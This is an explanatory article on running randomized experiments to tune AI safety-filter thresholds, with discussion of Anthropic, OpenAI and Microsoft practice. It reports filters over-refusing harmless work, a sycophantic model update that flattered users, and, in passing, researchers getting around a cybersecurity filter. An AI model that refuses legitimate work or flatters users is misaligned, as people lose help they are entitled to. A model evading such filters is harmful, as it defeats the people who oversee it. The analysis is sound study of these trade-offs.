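# Running randomized experiments on live users to tune AI safety filters

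## What is randomized when a safety filter is tested on users?

A live experiment on a safety filter gives different versions of the filter to randomly chosen users and compares the results. A safety filter is a classifier or rule that scores a request or an answer and can block it, replace it or send it elsewhere. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these filters around their chatbots because training a model to decline dangerous requests does not stop all of them. Every filter blocks some harmless requests and lets through some that it should have stopped, so whoever sets it up has to decide how much of each error to accept. Tests on prepared prompts help with that decision, but real users ask different questions and react to the replies. Companies therefore have a reason to compare settings on live traffic, as websites have long done with page layouts and advertisements.

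### One request through the system

A user might ask which household cleaners must never be mixed. This is a sensible safety question, but someone who wanted to make a toxic gas might ask it too.

An input classifier, which is a small model, first scores the request, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one such classifier, sent requests that scored below 0.3 straight to the chatbot and blocked those that scored 0.9 or more. For requests in between, the chatbot wrote an answer, and the user received it only if the classifier scored the answer below 0.5. Suppose the question about cleaners scores 0.55. The chatbot receives it and may decline to answer because of its own training. If it does answer, and the classifier gives the answer a score of, say, 0.2, the user sees the answer.

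The cut-off points in this arrangement are refusal thresholds, the classifier scores above which the filter acts. The study sorted each of its 970 test prompts into one of four outcomes (answered, refused by the model, blocked at input, blocked at output). The last three can look much the same to a user, but an experimenter needs to distinguish them. If a company loosens the input threshold, more requests reach the model, but the model declines some of them, so the number of answers rises by less than the number of input blocks falls.

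Production systems are more complex. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One change was an exchange classifier, which scores the request and answer together while the model is still writing, since some harmful answers look innocent on their own. In the final system, a probe, which is a classifier computed from the chatbot's internal activations with very little extra compute, scores all traffic. When its score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether to refuse. About 5.5% of traffic reached this second stage and 0.05% counted as refusals, so for most exchanges that cross the first threshold, the only effect is extra computation. *Building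 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a single probe with two thresholds at Google DeepMind. Low scores pass, high scores count as misuse, and a larger language model judges only the exchanges in between.

A filter can also respond to a flagged request without refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter that sends the request to a less capable model, which answers in place of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's guide for developers lists measures that range from a mild first step, delaying the answer while extra checks run, to completely blocking an individual user's identifier.

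### Moving the threshold

The table below uses invented numbers for 100,000 conversations. Without a filter, the chatbot would give a harmful answer in 100 of them, so the base rate of harm is 0.1%. The first row gives the counts when a filter acts on scores above 0.8, and the second row gives the counts for the same conversations after the company lowers the threshold to 0.6.

| Refusal threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, reached the user | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, answered |
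|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 200 | 99,700 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 98,900 |

A harmful answer that gets past the filter is a false negative. The harm rate, which is the share of conversations in which this happens, falls from 30 to 10 per 100,000. A harmless conversation that the filter blocks is a false positive. It is also an over-refusal, a broader term that includes harmless requests the model itself declines. False positives rise from 200 to 1,000. The company has therefore blocked 800 more harmless conversations to prevent 20 harmful answers, or 40 for each harmful answer prevented.

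When harm is this rare, even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless conversations. At the higher threshold, the filter wrongly blocks only 0.2% of harmless conversations, but those errors account for 200 of its 270 blocks. At the lower threshold, they account for 1,000 of 1,090. The two settings differ only in how they treat conversations in the narrow score band between the thresholds, from 0.6 to 0.8. This band contains 820 conversations, and both settings treat the other 99,180 alike.

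Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A wider margin blocks more harmless requests but misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic faced this tradeoff in June 2026. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

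A better classifier can sometimes reduce the trade-off between missing harm and diverting harmless requests, because it changes the scores themselves and not just the threshold at which the filter acts. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous material. But the announcement gives no figure for missed harm, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the drop came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

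### Who gets which version

An A/B test randomly assigns live users to two or more versions of a product and compares the outcomes. Each version, together with the users assigned to it, is called an arm. Usually one arm, the control, keeps the current filter, and another gets the new filter.

The assignment has to be random because people who run into refusals differ from people who don't. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give a parallel from Microsoft Office 365, where customers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel. Heavy use explains both, since heavy users run into more errors and seldom cancel. A chatbot company that compared its refused users with the rest would be misled in the same way, and probably more badly, because the refused group would also include most of the people who ask about dangerous subjects.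 Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in all these respects. If both groups are tested over the same period, a difference too large for chance must then come from the filter.

The company can randomize users, conversations or single messages. Most experiments randomize users and keep each person in the same arm on every visit. Kohavi and Longbotham give two reasons: people should have a consistent experience, and experimenters mostly want measures, such as visits per user, that make sense only for a whole person. Both reasons apply to safety filters. If each message were randomized separately, a user whose question was blocked could send it again and get an answer. This would confuse honest users and let dishonest ones retry until they got the lenient filter. The effects of refusals also add up over time. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how people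 respond to refusals, suggests that users may take an occasional refusal as caution and repeated refusals as incompetence. Randomizing by message could not detect this difference, because every user would get the same mix of strict and lenient treatment.

Smaller units are more numerous, which can make the test more sensitive for measures at the same level as the unit, such as blocks per conversation when conversations are randomized. They might suit a change few users would notice, such as a cheaper classifier that makes nearly the same decisions. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* points out that business customers typically expect the same product for everyone in the organization, which can mean randomizing whole companies instead of individual people. On a site without logins, a "user" is usually a browser cookie, so one person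 with a phone and a laptop may land in both arms.

The analysis has to account for which unit was randomized. If a company randomizes users but counts conversations, treating fifty conversations from one person as fifty independent observations will usually make the result look more certain than it is.

### Reading the result

Suppose a company keeps 50,000 users on its current filter, gives another 50,000 a stricter one, and measures how many return the following week. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, 60.0% of the first group return and 59.5% of the second. The company wants to know whether the stricter filter drove people away.

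The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two filters had the same effect. Here it is about 0.11, above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval is more informative, and runs from a loss of 1.1 percentage points to a gain of 0.1. Intervals calculated this way include the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the stricter filter lowers the share of users who return by half a percentage point, a test of this size would reach significance only about 36% of the time, whereas experimenters commonly plan for 80%. The company therefore has not shown that the stricter filter is harmless to its business, because the test was too small to tell.

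A p-value of 0.05 is often misread as a 5% chance that the finding is false. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) criticize a published test of two web pages in which 3 of 82 visitors responded to one design and 12 of 75 to the other, a rise of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. They estimate that the experiment's power, before it began, was about 3%. Even on a generous assumption about how often such changes work, they calculate a 63% chance that a significant result from such a weak test is false. Tests of safety filters can have the same problem because harmful answers are rare, so an experiment on a great many people may still rest on a dozen harmful conversations.

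### What can differ between the arms

A company can vary the filter's threshold, which is the simplest option, or the classifier behind it. It can also vary the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation, to change how readily the model itself declines requests.

Routing is a fourth possibility. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had started testing a system that could switch a conversation to another model when it touched on sensitive or emotional topics. The switch was temporary and happened message by message. OpenAI (2025) later gave signs of acute distress as an example of a trigger. An experiment on such a router can still assign by user, so that some people have the router and others don't, even though it acts on single messages.

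An experiment can also randomize the wording of the refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five ways of responding: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection, a general answer without usable detail, and full compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people often found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. Two filters that block the same requests can therefore get different reactions, so a company that changes both the threshold and the wording in a single new arm will not know which change its users responded to.

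### From test prompts to live users

Companies usually order their checks to delay exposing users to a new filter for as long as possible. The first check is offline evaluation, in which the company runs the filter on a fixed set of prompts that people or models have already labelled harmful or harmless. The second is replay, in which the company generates new answers to past conversations using an unreleased model or filter. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts the bad answers. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The third check is the shadow test, in which the new filter runs on live traffic and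 the company records its decisions without acting on them. A small A/B test follows. Kohavi and Longbotham advise starting with a small percentage of users, to catch egregious errors, before moving to an even split. The final step is a staged rollout, in which the company extends the new version to a growing share of users and can still reverse the change.

The early checks can be wrong about live traffic even on something as simple as the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one system refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. A shadow test can reveal such a gap without refusing anybody. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* explains that it is also efficient, because both versions process the same users'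 input and so chance differences between two groups of people don't affect the comparison.

A shadow test cannot measure how people react to a new filter, because every user gets the old version's reply. Suppose the new filter would have blocked the second message of a long conversation. The later messages in the log all come from someone who got an answer. Someone who got a refusal might have rephrased the question, explained that they were a nurse, tried another company's chatbot or given up. If the new filter is more lenient, the log has no follow-ups to the answers it would have allowed, and a harmless exchange may turn harmful in a follow-up. OpenAI's form of replay has the same limit, since it simulates one response at a time. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, so the limit may not matter much for counting bad answers.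 It matters a great deal for learning whether people come back after a refusal, which can be measured only if some users are refused.

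## What have AI companies published about tuning filters on live traffic?

AI companies often publish refusal rates for their filters, but similar numbers can come from very different procedures. A company can score stored conversations and set the filter's threshold so that it would block, say, one in a thousand, in which case the company chose the 0.1% rate itself. In a shadow test, the company runs the filter on current traffic without blocking anything and counts what it would have blocked. Only a randomized experiment shows how the filter affects users.

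Anthropic has published detailed figures from calibration and shadow testing. OpenAI and Microsoft have mainly described how they run experiments on users, rather than what they found about filters.

### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the filters that Anthropic later rebuilt as the two-stage system described above. These filters are classifiers trained on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content.

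The researchers reported refusal rates for three versions. A prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tuned almost entirely to resist attacks, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. An improved version with the same scope had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. The 0.38% figure that Anthropic quotes in later publications is for a narrower system that covered only chemical weapons.

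That narrower system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, so the researchers had two thresholds to set. They tried many combinations and kept the pair that caught the most attacks in a prepared collection, subject to three limits on false positives. The system's refusal rate could exceed the unfiltered model's by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. It could also refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single-turn queries. The researchers had to use their judgment to set these limits, since they depend on how much over-refusal users should put up with.

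The researchers then checked the result on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai's free and paying users. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic described this increase as not statistically significant when it announced the paper.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic computed its error bars with the formula for a single proportion, as if the filtered and unfiltered models had handled separate samples. If both handled the same 5,000 conversations, as the description suggests, a paired comparison would be more sensitive because it uses only the conversations where the two models' results differ. Microsoft recommends paired tests for shadow experiments for this reason. Adding a filter to a model can only increase refusals, so 19 extra refusals are hard to attribute to chance. Some may still be noise, since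 a model can decline a borderline question on one run and answer it on the next.

If all 19 added refusals were real, a 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.23% to 0.59% of conversations. The sample was therefore too small to tell whether the filter added a refusal in one conversation in 430 or one in 170. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on people who ask them.

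### Calibration and shadow testing in the 2026 system

For the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler target. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that means refusing the 100 with the highest scores. Hardly anyone in WildChat is trying to build a weapon, so nearly every refusal is presumably a mistake, and the researchers don't have to label the conversations one by one. They can then compare classifiers with the same refusal rate by how many attacks each one stops.

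In their first two-stage cascade, they applied this target only to the second classifier. They set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal attack tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier.

The 0.1% target was a poor predictor of the cascade's refusal rate, which was 0.036% on Anthropic's own traffic. Part of the gap arose because the target applied only to the second classifier, while an exchange had to trip both to be refused. But the two single-stage systems mentioned earlier also refused less than the target.

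The rates given earlier for the final system, 5.5% of traffic escalated and 0.05% refused, come from a shadow test that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The second stage cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe had flagged. Engineers can use these rates to estimate how much computing the system needs, but not how many flags were mistakes, since some flagged exchanges may be genuine attempts at misuse.

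Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, is less precise than the paper on both points. It calls the month a "deployment" and gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. In the paper, the month is a shadow deployment, in which users would have received no refusals from the new filter, and the 0.05% is a share of all queries. The paper is itself unclear about whether the final system's refusal rate in a comparison of systems counts real refusals or hypothetical ones. In an appendix, the researchers write that the rates in that comparison come from the first week after deployment.

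Anthropic's summary also reports an 87% drop from the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase over an unfiltered model, in a sample of 5,000 conversations, for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the total flag rate on a month of queries, for a filter with a wider scope. Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they also built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that rate to 0.050% is about a third.

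### Four systems compared

The table below gives Cunningham and colleagues' main results for their four systems. A red team is a group of people whom a company pays to try to defeat its safeguards. Here, the red team tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single method got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

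| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

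The very large saving in computing is well supported, but the evidence on robustness is much weaker. The final system has the lowest discovery rate, but the rates for all the systems are based on only 21 vulnerabilities, one of which was found in the final system. If the last-generation system and the final one were equally easy to break, a split at least as favorable to the final system as 13 to 1 would still occur about 15% of the time, given how many queries each received. Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats queries as independent, when in practice one person may send thousands while working on a single idea.

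The improvement is still plausible, although the discovery rates alone do not establish it. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic gave the red team sample questions with the marking criteria and raised the maximum reward, which should have made successful attacks more likely. Yet the red team found only one against the final system, after 30 hours.

The final system refused more traffic than the two before it, including nearly 40% more than the cascade, or about 14 extra queries in every 100,000. The comparison cannot confirm that the new filter is stricter or makes more mistakes, because the systems protected different models. The last-generation system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Sonnet 4.5. People who choose different models may ask about different subjects, so a filter for weapons-related questions could refuse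 their queries at different rates even if it had not changed.

An A/B test would have removed this doubt. Anthropic could have randomly assigned half of one model's users in one month to the cascade and half to the new system, then attributed the difference in refusals to the filter. The researchers did not measure refusals or safety this way. They calculated refusal rates from traffic counts, and their evidence on safety comes from paid attackers, who were not meant to be a random sample of users. Measuring the two separately may be sensible for a filter against weapons of mass destruction, since the people Anthropic most wants to stop are probably too few to appear in an ordinary experiment.

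### Counting the mistakes of the Fable filters

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has much broader filters. They cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

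That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the shadow test, because it is a share of sessions rather than requests, and a session can contain many requests. If a filter flagged 0.05% of requests at random, and every session had 100 requests, the filter would trigger in nearly 5% of sessions, almost a hundred times the per-request rate. This example shows how much the choice of unit alone can change a published figure, but it doesn't explain Fable 5's rate, because real flags tend to cluster and Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects.

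The rate also depends on who is asking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a set of ten tests, found that Fable 5 handed roughly 8% of tasks, most of them science questions, to a weaker model. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The average of less than 5% might therefore include novelists who never triggered the filter and biologists who triggered it constantly.

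Anthropic's figure counts every trigger, whether right or wrong, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. To count false positives themselves, a company has to decide what the filter should have let through. After it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four tiers:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filter should always block.
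- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break into a system), which the filter should also block for now.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, of which Anthropic expects to allow many requests while still blocking a large fraction.
- Benign use, such as debugging or installing security patches, which the filter should allow.

The number of false positives could change a good deal depending on whether it includes requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose as part of its safety margin. Many scans of public websites are blocked for this reason, which makes them harder to classify than a blocked debugging request, which is clearly a mistake.

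The tiers can also change. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it began letting the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs, where attackers have more to gain from the search. *Made with Fable 5.1* first says that the company's new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives. It later says that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session, and attributes part of the fall to the new permission. An intervention is any trigger, including a correct one. If a company permits something it used to forbid, its filter will intervene less often without getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

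Anthropic's figure for biology has a similar problem. In August, Anthropic announced an 85% cut in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it described the same improvement as 85% fewer triggers on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements could be true if almost all the earlier fallbacks came from such questions. If they did not, the two figures have different denominators, and professional biologists would have seen a much smaller reduction in fallbacks than 85%.

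These announcements also tend to give numbers only for the kind of error that improved. In June, Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests its tightened cybersecurity filter flagged, and in August it gave no number for missed harm. Judging whether either change was worth making requires both numbers for that change.

### How Anthropic labels a false positive

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model, describes the company's method for cybersecurity more fully. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. It then compared how many of these sessions the filters of different models would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those of Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

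This design has an advantage over the comparison of four systems above because every filter was tested on the same sessions. But those sessions came from people using older models. Someone who pays for a stronger model may give it longer and more ambitious jobs, and a long job gives a filter more chances to trigger. The result also depends on the judge model. If the judge and the filter make the same mistakes about what counts as defensive work, the count will miss them.

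To measure missed harm, Anthropic ran the filters on a set of harmful examples. Fable 5.1's filters caught essentially all of them, and Anthropic describes the test as fully saturated. This makes it a weak check on the new, more permissive settings, because if the old and new filters both score close to 100%, the test cannot show a small increase in missed harm. A harder set of examples might. In a separate test on finding vulnerabilities, Sonnet 5's filters did not catch all of the forbidden requests. They also blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's, so the results look like the trade-off expected from a more lenient filter.

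Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable at cyberattacks, and it accepts that the filter will still block some harmless work. The choice reflects a judgment about how bad a missed attack would be, not only the false-positive rate. An A/B test could measure how the wider margin affects ordinary users, but not how much preventing an attack is worth.

Some of the evidence comes from complaints. In June 2026 Anthropic abandoned a set of safeguards that had acted on Fable 5 requests without notifying users. Willison (2026) reproduced the company's explanation that hidden safeguards could be narrow and cause very few false positives, whereas visible ones have to be more robust because attackers can probe them. According to a longer extract in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company expected the change to cause more false positives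 while it improved the classifiers. It also told users they could report a mistaken flag by sending feedback, clicking thumbs-down on the fallback or filing an appeal.

Visibility thus leads to more mistakes but also makes them easier to find. User reports alone still give a skewed picture. Microsoft warns that people who leave ratings do not represent all users. An honest user whose request is wrongly blocked may also stop using the product without reporting the mistake. Anthropic can look for unreported mistakes because it keeps traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. It has since announced arrangements that let some business customers avoid this retention.

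OpenAI has faced the same problem with Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. On the blog of the software vendor Waxell, Kelly quotes OpenAI's warning of September 1, 2026 that the system "may occasionally flag legitimate activity as potential cyber misuse". The warning also covers work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The two companies' filters are hard to compare on this point because Anthropic gave percentages, while OpenAI wrote only "occasionally" in this warning.

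### OpenAI's tests before a release

OpenAI has confirmed that it runs randomized experiments on live users before it releases a model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for updating ChatGPT as of May 2025. Staff first ran the candidate model on stored test sets for subjects such as mathematics, coding and general conversation. Experts then talked to it, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

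OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. They focused on direct harm by malicious users but also covered high-stakes conversations, such as those about suicide or health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI added red-teaming and tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. If a candidate looked like an improvement after these checks, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. It judged the test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

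In this arrangement, safety is mostly a condition for entering the experiment, which measures whether people like the model. A new version could pass the stored tests, give real users slightly more harmful answers, and still do well in the A/B test, because none of the listed measures counts harmful answers. A person who asked for something harmful and got it might click thumbs-up.

OpenAI found a gap of this kind after it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and concluded that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals. It promised to improve the tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. These measures concern new versions of the model, and OpenAI does not say in the post whether a change to a refusal threshold goes through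 the same process.

### Microsoft's metrics and sequence of experiments

Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs*, which dates from the early period of ChatGPT and Bing Chat, recommends two safety metrics for A/B tests of products built on language models: the share of prompts that the content filter rejects, and the share of responses that return no content because of the filter. Both come from the logs of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. The logs also record the category of the suspected harm, so an experimenter can see whether a rise in blocks comes from, say, violence or sexual content.

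How to interpret these measures depends on what differs between the arms. Suppose one arm gets a new model, the filter stays the same, and the share of blocked responses rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. The new model is probably writing more objectionable text. If instead the model stays the same and one arm gets a stricter threshold, the same rise is expected, and it doesn't show whether the extra blocks were correct. In both cases, the harm rate can't be calculated from logs of blocked responses, because it measures the harm that the filter missed. To estimate it, somebody has to examine a sample of the conversations that the filter allowed.

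Several of Microsoft's other measures could help show how people respond to a refusal. One is the edit distance between a user's successive prompts, the number of small changes needed to turn one into the next. A short distance after a block suggests that the person is rewording the same question. Microsoft also tracks whether users return to the feature and how many responses they see, which can be fewer than the model produced because moderation removes some. It also measures the computing spent on responses that give the user nothing. A filter adds to this waste when it blocks finished answers rather than requests.

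Microsoft recommends running a dark-mode experiment before launching a feature. The product loads the feature's components but shows the customer nothing, which tests speed and reliability. Next comes a "0-1" experiment, which compares a group that has the feature with one that doesn't. During this experiment, the company watches guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if other metrics improve. Once the feature is established, later changes go through a shadow experiment and then a "1-N" experiment, Microsoft's name for an ordinary A/B test between versions.

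Microsoft wrote this sequence for features such as text suggestions, but most of it transfers easily to a safety filter. Dark mode, for example, would show whether a new classifier slows the product down. The 0-1 experiment is harder to transfer because its control arm would have no filter. A company might accept that when testing a filter against mild profanity, but it is very unlikely to when testing one against bioweapons.

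Microsoft reports no results in the guidance. None of the company figures in this section comes from an experiment that randomly assigned users to one of two refusal thresholds and counted the harmful answers they received. An outsider judging a threshold has to combine red-team results, block rates and user ratings, which come from different people and often different versions of the system.

Companies may well run such experiments without publishing them. OpenAI and Microsoft evidently have the means, and a company would have reasons to keep the results private. If it published them, attackers would learn that some accounts have a weaker filter than others, and there would be a public record of how many harmful answers the company had let through for the experiment.

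## Which measure should decide, harm or over-refusal?

Before a company runs an experiment on its filter, it has to decide which results would make it keep the new version. It can't decide by harm or over-refusal alone, because a filter could eliminate the first by blocking every conversation or the second by blocking nothing. The company has to weigh the two errors against each other, and the most direct way is to assign a number to how bad each one is.

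### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Let c be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless conversation, L the cost of delivering a harmful answer, and p the probability that a particular conversation would lead to a harmful answer. Blocking is a mistake only if the conversation was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Letting the conversation through is a mistake only if it was harmful, so its expected cost is pL. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to make whichever decision has the lower expected cost. The filter should therefore block when

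pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (c + L).

The threshold for blocking depends only on the ratio of L to c. If a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal (L = 10c), the filter should block when p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. If it is a thousand times as bad (L = 1,000c), the threshold falls to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At that threshold, the company accepts up to 1,000 wrong refusals to prevent one harmful answer.

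In the invented example from the first section, lowering the refusal threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 blocked 40 more harmless conversations for each additional harmful answer prevented. The change is worthwhile only if L is more than 40c. At L = 10c, the total loss per 100,000 conversations rises from 500c to 1,100c, which is more than the 1,000c with no filter. At L = 1,000c, it falls from 30,200c to 11,000c. Two people who agree on every number in that table could still disagree about the threshold because they disagree about L, and a larger experiment would not resolve that disagreement.

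Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, gives something close to these ratios in words. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking mean ill, because they could do little damage or because everyone else benefits a great deal. As thresholds, these correspond to an L of about 1,000c, about 1,000,000c and less than c. This reading is loose, since many people who could misuse an answer never would, and Anthropic wrote the passage to guide the model's judgment, not to set its filters. But it suggests that no single ratio will suit every subject.

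### When a score is not a probability

The rule requires a probability, so a classifier's scores can be used directly only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the conversations that score 0.3 are harmful, and likewise for other scores. The scores in the invented example are badly calibrated, since only 20 of the 820 conversations that scored between 0.6 and 0.8 were harmful (2.4%). A company with L = 10c that treated these scores as probabilities would set its threshold at 0.091 and block all 820 conversations, although their average risk is far below the 9.1% at which blocking becomes worthwhile.

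A classifier that is calibrated on a test set may not be calibrated on live traffic. Suppose half the prompts in a test set are harmful and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on it. A prompt that scores 0.99 then has a 99% chance of being harmful. If only one live conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the same score corresponds to a chance of about 9%, assuming that harmful and harmless prompts each look the same in both places. That is just below the threshold for L = 10c.

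Very low thresholds have the opposite problem, because they can block harmless prompts. At a threshold of 0.001, the filter can block a prompt that scores only slightly above zero. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, harmless prompts written to sound dangerous had an average score of 0.14, above both of the thresholds worked out earlier. A few high scores could account for that average, so it doesn't show how many of these prompts the filter would block.

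The same study shows how much the choice of measure matters when nobody states how bad each kind of error is. It used F1, a common accuracy score that combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. For the filter alone, the best threshold was 0.60. When the researchers scored the final decisions of the filter and chatbot together, using an average of F1 for harmful and safe prompts, the best threshold was 0.74. Neither calculation accounts for how bad a harmful answer would be.

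A company can correct poor calibration by having people label a sample of conversations from each score band, then setting the threshold where the share of harmful ones passes c/(c + L). It can also skip the probabilities and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled data. The documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, illustrates this second method with loans, where accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. Both methods need labelled conversations that resemble live traffic. When L = 1,000c, they need a great many, because the company has to distinguish a band with 0.05% harmful conversations from one with 0.2%.

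Harms also differ in severity, and a single threshold ignores this. Suppose one request has a 20% chance of producing an insult, which the company rates at L = 2c, and another has a 0.5% chance of producing real help with a pathogen, rated at L = 1,000c. The blocking thresholds are 33% and 0.1%, so the filter should allow the first request and block the second, even though the first is 40 times as likely to end in harm. The library's documentation gives a similar example from card fraud, where the cost of an error depends on the size of the transaction. The equivalent for a safety filter is a separate threshold for each category of harm.

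### Who sets the costs and who bears them

The company chooses the values of L and c, whether or not it writes them down. If it moves its threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example, it is acting as though L were at least 40c. Anthropic says the weight of a harm should depend on considerations such as whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, whether the information is freely available and whether the person at risk has consented. It also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, which implies that c is not zero. The harms it lists include legal and reputational damage to Anthropic itself.

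A wrong refusal hurts the user who asked, and if such users leave, the company will see it in its figures fairly soon. A harmful answer often hurts someone else. When a chatbot helps write a convincing scam, the victim is probably in neither arm of the experiment, and the scammer is satisfied with the answer. A company that estimates c and L from user behavior will therefore estimate c reasonably well and L poorly.

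The errors are also uneven among users. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models. On a collection of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that referred to Jewish people. A related model refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage. Airavata, a model developed for India, gave harmful responses to 4.2% of toxic prompts overall but to 9.0% of those about mental disability. These errors came from the models themselves and not a separate filter, but a filter could fail in the same way, and an experiment that reports only averages would miss it.

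### Three rules for making the decision

Suppose a company is comparing its current filter with three alternatives. The current and strict filters are the two from the earlier example. The rates in the table are invented and, for now, assumed to be exact, so none of the differences between them are due to chance.

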